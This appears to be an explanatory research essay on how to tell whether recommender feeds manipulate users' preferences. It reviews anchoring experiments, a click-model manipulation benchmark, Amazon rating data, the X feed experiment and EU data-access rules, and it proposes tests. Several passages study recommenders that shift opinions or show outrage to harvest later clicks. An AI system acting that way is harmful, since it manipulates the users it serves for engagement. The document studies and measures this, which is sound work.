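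Suppose a feed shows a woman 20 posts about cycling in one week, and she clicks on 2 of them. Ten weeks later it shows her 40 in a week, and she clicks on 12. She may have come to enjoy cycling more. She may have learned that the council is building a cycle lane to her office, which makes the posts more useful to her without changing what she values. She is also seeing twice as many of them, and the system may have become better at guessing which ones she likes.

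A user's clicks on cycling posts could rise only because the feed shows her more of them and selects them better. Suppose she has always clicked on 5% of posts about racing and 30% of posts about repairs. If the first week had 16 racing posts and 4 repair posts, she would make 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 clicks. If all 40 later posts were about repairs, she would make 12. An analyst who had every post labeled only as "cycling" would see her click rate triple from 10% to 30% and might conclude that the feed had changed her taste.

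Ashton and Franklin add that the system may have taught users to behave in ways that raise its objective. For example, a user might click on every repair post because she has noticed that the feed drops subjects she ignores.

To tell a change in a user's preferences from other explanations for a change in her clicks, an analyst has to assume how much clicks depend on a post's position and on what else is on the screen. The analyst also has to describe posts in enough detail that she would find any two with the same description equally attractive. Otherwise, a recommender that gets better at guessing what she already likes may seem to have changed her tastes. A third assumption is that the rule connecting preferences to clicks stays the same over time. In the choice model that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022, the odds of picking one item over another depend on the user's consistency, β,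 multiplied by the difference in how much she likes them. Suppose she used to pick repair posts three times as often as news and now picks them nine times as often. Her preference for repair posts may have doubled in strength, or she may have become twice as consistent. Her picks fit both explanations equally well, so an analyst who holds β fixed is assuming that her preference changed.

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. The platform could fill a few places in every feed at random and compare her responses to the same kinds of random posts ten weeks apart. This would largely remove the effects of exposure and of the recommender's better guesses. The platform could also give a randomly chosen group a different feed to measure how many people take up cycling anyway.

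A new taste would still be hard to separate from new information, because both make a post more attractive. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a field experiment on the film site MovieLens that separated the effect of showing people a film from the effect of recommending it. Recommendations raised consumption by more than exposure alone did. If this is partly because people learn from a recommendation that they would probably enjoy the film, some of the extra viewing comes from users who are better informed but whose tastes haven't changed.

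### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Some of the earliest evidence comes from laboratory experiments on predicted ratings, the stars a site displays as its estimate of how much someone will like an item. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 206 people were shown the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them also saw a made-up prediction of their own rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The table shows the average ratings they then gave.

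| Displayed prediction | Seen before the episode | Seen after the episode | Seen before, from a system "in its early stages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| 1.5 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.83 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22. Seeing a prediction moved people's ratings towards it, unless they had reason to think the system was unreliable.

A second experiment, with 197 people, used a working recommender and raised or lowered its real predictions by 1.5 points. Ratings were again higher when the displayed prediction was raised than when it was lowered, by about half a point. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for every point the experimenters added to or subtracted from the prediction.

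These experiments show that a recommender can influence the data it learns from. If a prediction is one point too high and seeing it raises the user's own rating by 0.35, the recorded error is only 0.65. The system looks more accurate than it is, and the next round of training uses the inflated rating as if it were the user's own opinion.

The experiments provide less evidence that anyone's preferences changed. The prediction had the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode, so it probably influenced how they chose a number rather than how much they enjoyed watching. People also gave all their ratings within minutes of seeing the prediction. The 2013 journal version is titled *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this older work uses "manipulation" in a different sense from theirs. The experimenters chose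 the false numbers, and no recommender had an incentive to show them, so the experiments fit the accounts of manipulation as trickery or hidden influence much better than the criteria based on incentives or intentions.

### A benchmark built on click models

Zhu and colleagues, who published the final version of their benchmark in 2024, define a user's initial preference for an item as the probability that she would click on it if she saw it alone. Her favourites are the items with the highest probabilities. For any ranking, they then measure the click rate C, which is the proportion of displayed items that get a click, and F, the share of those clicks that go to favourites. If C₀ and F₀ are the figures for a ranking in order of initial preference, the manipulation score is

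exp( max[(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0] + max[(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0] )

A score of 1 means no manipulation. The score rises when a ranking gets more clicks or sends fewer of them to favourites.

One example uses a decoy, an option that makes a similar but better one look attractive. A traveller can choose a fast, expensive journey, which is her favourite, or a slow, cheap one. The decoy is slower than the cheap journey and costs more. The click rate is 25.6% when the favourite is at the top, and half the clicks go to the favourite. When the cheap journey and its decoy are at the top, the click rate rises to 26.4%, but the favourite's share of clicks falls to 24%.

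The second order scores 1.44 compared with the first. Nearly all of this comes from the favourite's lost clicks, and the score would still be 1.42 if total clicks had not risen. Zhu and colleagues wanted to measure only manipulation that increases clicks, but their formula does not require an increase. Some of the favourite's loss also comes from its move to third place, where the simulated travellers look only 60% of the time, rather than from the decoy.

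They also ran the benchmark on a model of user behaviour fitted to the logs of a search engine:

| Ranking | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of initial preference | 19.6% | 84% | 1 |
| Three trained algorithms | 20.1–20.3% | 72–75% | 1.12–1.15 |
| Chosen for the most clicks | 23.2% | 55% | 1.38 |

Half of the records used to train the algorithms came from the top ranking and half from the bottom one. In general, the larger the share of records from the click-maximising ranking, the more the algorithms resembled it. A company that replaced a manipulative recommender could therefore bring back some of the manipulation by training the new one on the old one's logs.

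Zhu and colleagues conclude from this experiment that real users can be heavily manipulated, but no real person saw any of these rankings. The fitted model predicted the clicks, even for lists that the search engine may never have shown to users. Searching for the ranking with the most predicted clicks also tends to favor rankings whose clicks the model overestimates, so the bottom row is probably the least reliable.

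A similar experiment used logs from the games company NetEase and measured how much users' lists of favourites changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for a completely different list. The lists shifted by 0.77 under a recommender trained to maximise clicks and by 0.65 under the ranking in order of initial preference, which represents no manipulation. Comparing the lists only before and after would mean attributing all 0.77 to the click-maximising recommender, although its shift was only 0.12 larger than the other ranking's.

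### Twenty years of book ratings

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) investigated whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their preferences. He started with about 51 million book ratings that some 15 million users had posted between 1998 and 2018. He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury had devised for film ratings.

For each period and each category of book, such as thrillers, the analyst multiplies each of a user's star ratings by how well the book fits the category, then adds up the results. The total is the user's revealed preference for that category. Her normal range extends two standard deviations either side of her recent average. If her revealed preference rises above this range and later falls below it, she has left the category. The barrier is the sum of her revealed preferences between those two points,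 so it is higher for someone who rated many thrillers during that time.

About 50,600 users had left at least one category in this sense. After adjusting for how many books each user had rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the twenty years.

The cause of the growth is hard to identify. The data do not include what people browse and buy, on which Amazon largely bases its recommendations, or a comparison group of readers without recommendations. The measure also adds up stars, so the barrier would rise by 10% if everyone's ratings became 10% more generous while their reading stayed the same. A larger catalogue of thrillers might also raise the barrier by giving fans more to read before they lost interest.

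The measure also covers only people who left. If recommendations kept a reader on thrillers for twenty years, she would have no barrier in the data, although a critic of Amazon would worry most about her case. Rystrøm says his results are no "smoking gun" and notes that they apply only to very active reviewers. He suggests auditing recommenders with fake accounts that behave in controlled ways. Such accounts can show what a system recommends to different kinds of user, but not how it changes users' preferences, because the accounts have none.

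### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Randomised experiments on live feeds avoid many of these problems because the two groups differ, on average, only in their feeds. A 2020 experiment moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. This changed what they saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

These feeds may have had political influence that the experiment could not detect, because everyone in it had been using the default feed beforehand. If the algorithm had already changed people's views and the change lasted, switching it off would have no effect, however large the original influence.

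Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users in the United States to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

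The middle column of the table compares people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological one. The last column compares people who switched the other way with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. All figures are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
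| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and current-events questions. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

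A browser extension recorded what some participants saw. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed chronological throughout. If they had switched the algorithm off, they would still have seen some of what it had introduced them to.

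This is good evidence that once a user has used the algorithm, putting her on a chronological feed doesn't show what she would think without its influence. It is weaker evidence that the change in opinions lasts, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off. The people in the two columns also differ. The algorithmic feed was the default, so those on the chronological one had mostly chosen it, and they were slightly older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but could not rule out differences in personality. People who want control over their feeds might also react more strongly when they lose it.

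According to Gauthier and colleagues, an experiment that paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own standard of significance. Deactivation may have had effects when the chronological feed did not because it also stops people from seeing the accounts they followed on the algorithm's advice.

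But even someone who never opens the feed can feel its influence through her friends. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model a user who ignores every recommendation. Her opinion is then a weighted average of her original opinion and her friends' current ones:

x = α/(α + β) × (her original opinion) + β/(α + β) × (her friends' average opinion)

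Here α and β are the weights she gives to each. Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, everybody starts at 0, and the feed has moved her friends to 0.4. If she weights the two equally, she ends up at 0.2. An experiment that compared her with her friends would find a difference of 0.2 and miss half of the feed's influence on them. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X all assigned feeds to individuals, so they measure the effect of a person's own feed while nearly everyone else's stays the same.

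None of these results shows which criterion the X feed met. Opinions differed from what they would have been on a chronological feed, and engagement rose, but the experiment does not show that the change in opinions caused any of the extra engagement. Without that link, there is no evidence that the algorithm had an incentive to make people more conservative. The experiment also does not show whether people changed their minds because of good arguments.

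### What outside researchers can obtain

Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's help because the platform let users choose between the two feeds. For most other questions, researchers depend on data that only the platform has. As Carroll and colleagues point out, companies keep their recommenders secret partly to stop people from gaming them, and have little reason to help anyone demonstrate manipulation.

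Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can ask for data that are publicly accessible. Since October 2025, researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can also apply for internal data. These researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure. Their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to elections, public debate and mental health.

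The detailed rules give examples of what researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and how they responded, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries different versions of its service on random groups of users. The test results may be the most valuable, because platforms constantly test different rankings this way. However, a company that tracked only clicks and watch time during a test cannot supply data on users' opinions. Companies can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

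Even public data can be hard to get. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Article 38 of the Act may help experimenters more. It requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. Researchers can therefore pay people to switch between the two versions, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, without the company's permission.

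### An experiment for each criterion

Researchers could test whether a feed bypasses or misuses reason by repeating the X experiment with factual questions added, to see whether people's beliefs became less accurate. They could then tell a random half of each group how the platform had selected their posts. If only the people on the algorithmic feed changed their opinions back, the influence probably depended on their not knowing how the posts were selected. The chronological group needs a similar notice because, as with the warning labels on chatbots, people may distrust anything that comes with one.

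To test for an incentive, the platform could show a random group of users extra posts that provoke outrage for a week, then give everybody the same feed. If that group clicked more than other users in the following weeks, by enough to make up for any clicks lost at the start, a recommender trained to maximize clicks over the whole period would have an incentive to repeat the treatment. Researchers would also need to know the recommender's actual training objective and its horizon. They could not fully separate the effect of hooking people from, say, that of greater trust in the site, because no experiment can isolate the contribution of one causal path over several steps.

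The retraining test for intention is difficult because it needs a simulator of how people change, but a cruder version could use real records. Engineers would train a second copy of the recommender, crediting each recommendation with the later clicks of a similar user whose feed had been random. This copy could not earn more reward by influencing what a user clicked later. If it stopped showing outrage in the early weeks and the original did not, the original had been showing outrage to get later clicks. The test would not reveal whether those clicks came from hooked or satisfied users.

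To test for departures from natural preferences, the experiment should begin with new users, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow. One group would have the chronological feed throughout, another would have the algorithmic feed throughout, and a third would switch from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one after six months. If the third group came to resemble the first, the algorithm's effects would be temporary. The platform should assign whole circles of friends to the same group to limit how much the groups influence each other. It could also add a group that agreed to stay off the platform.

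Outsiders could run the test of reason with paid volunteers. Gauthier and colleagues mention a study that used a browser extension to reorder posts in X's feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing political party. The experiments on incentives and intentions require control over the recommender or its training, and the one on natural preferences requires control over what new users see from their first day. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data that a company already holds, but not a right to have the company run an experiment.
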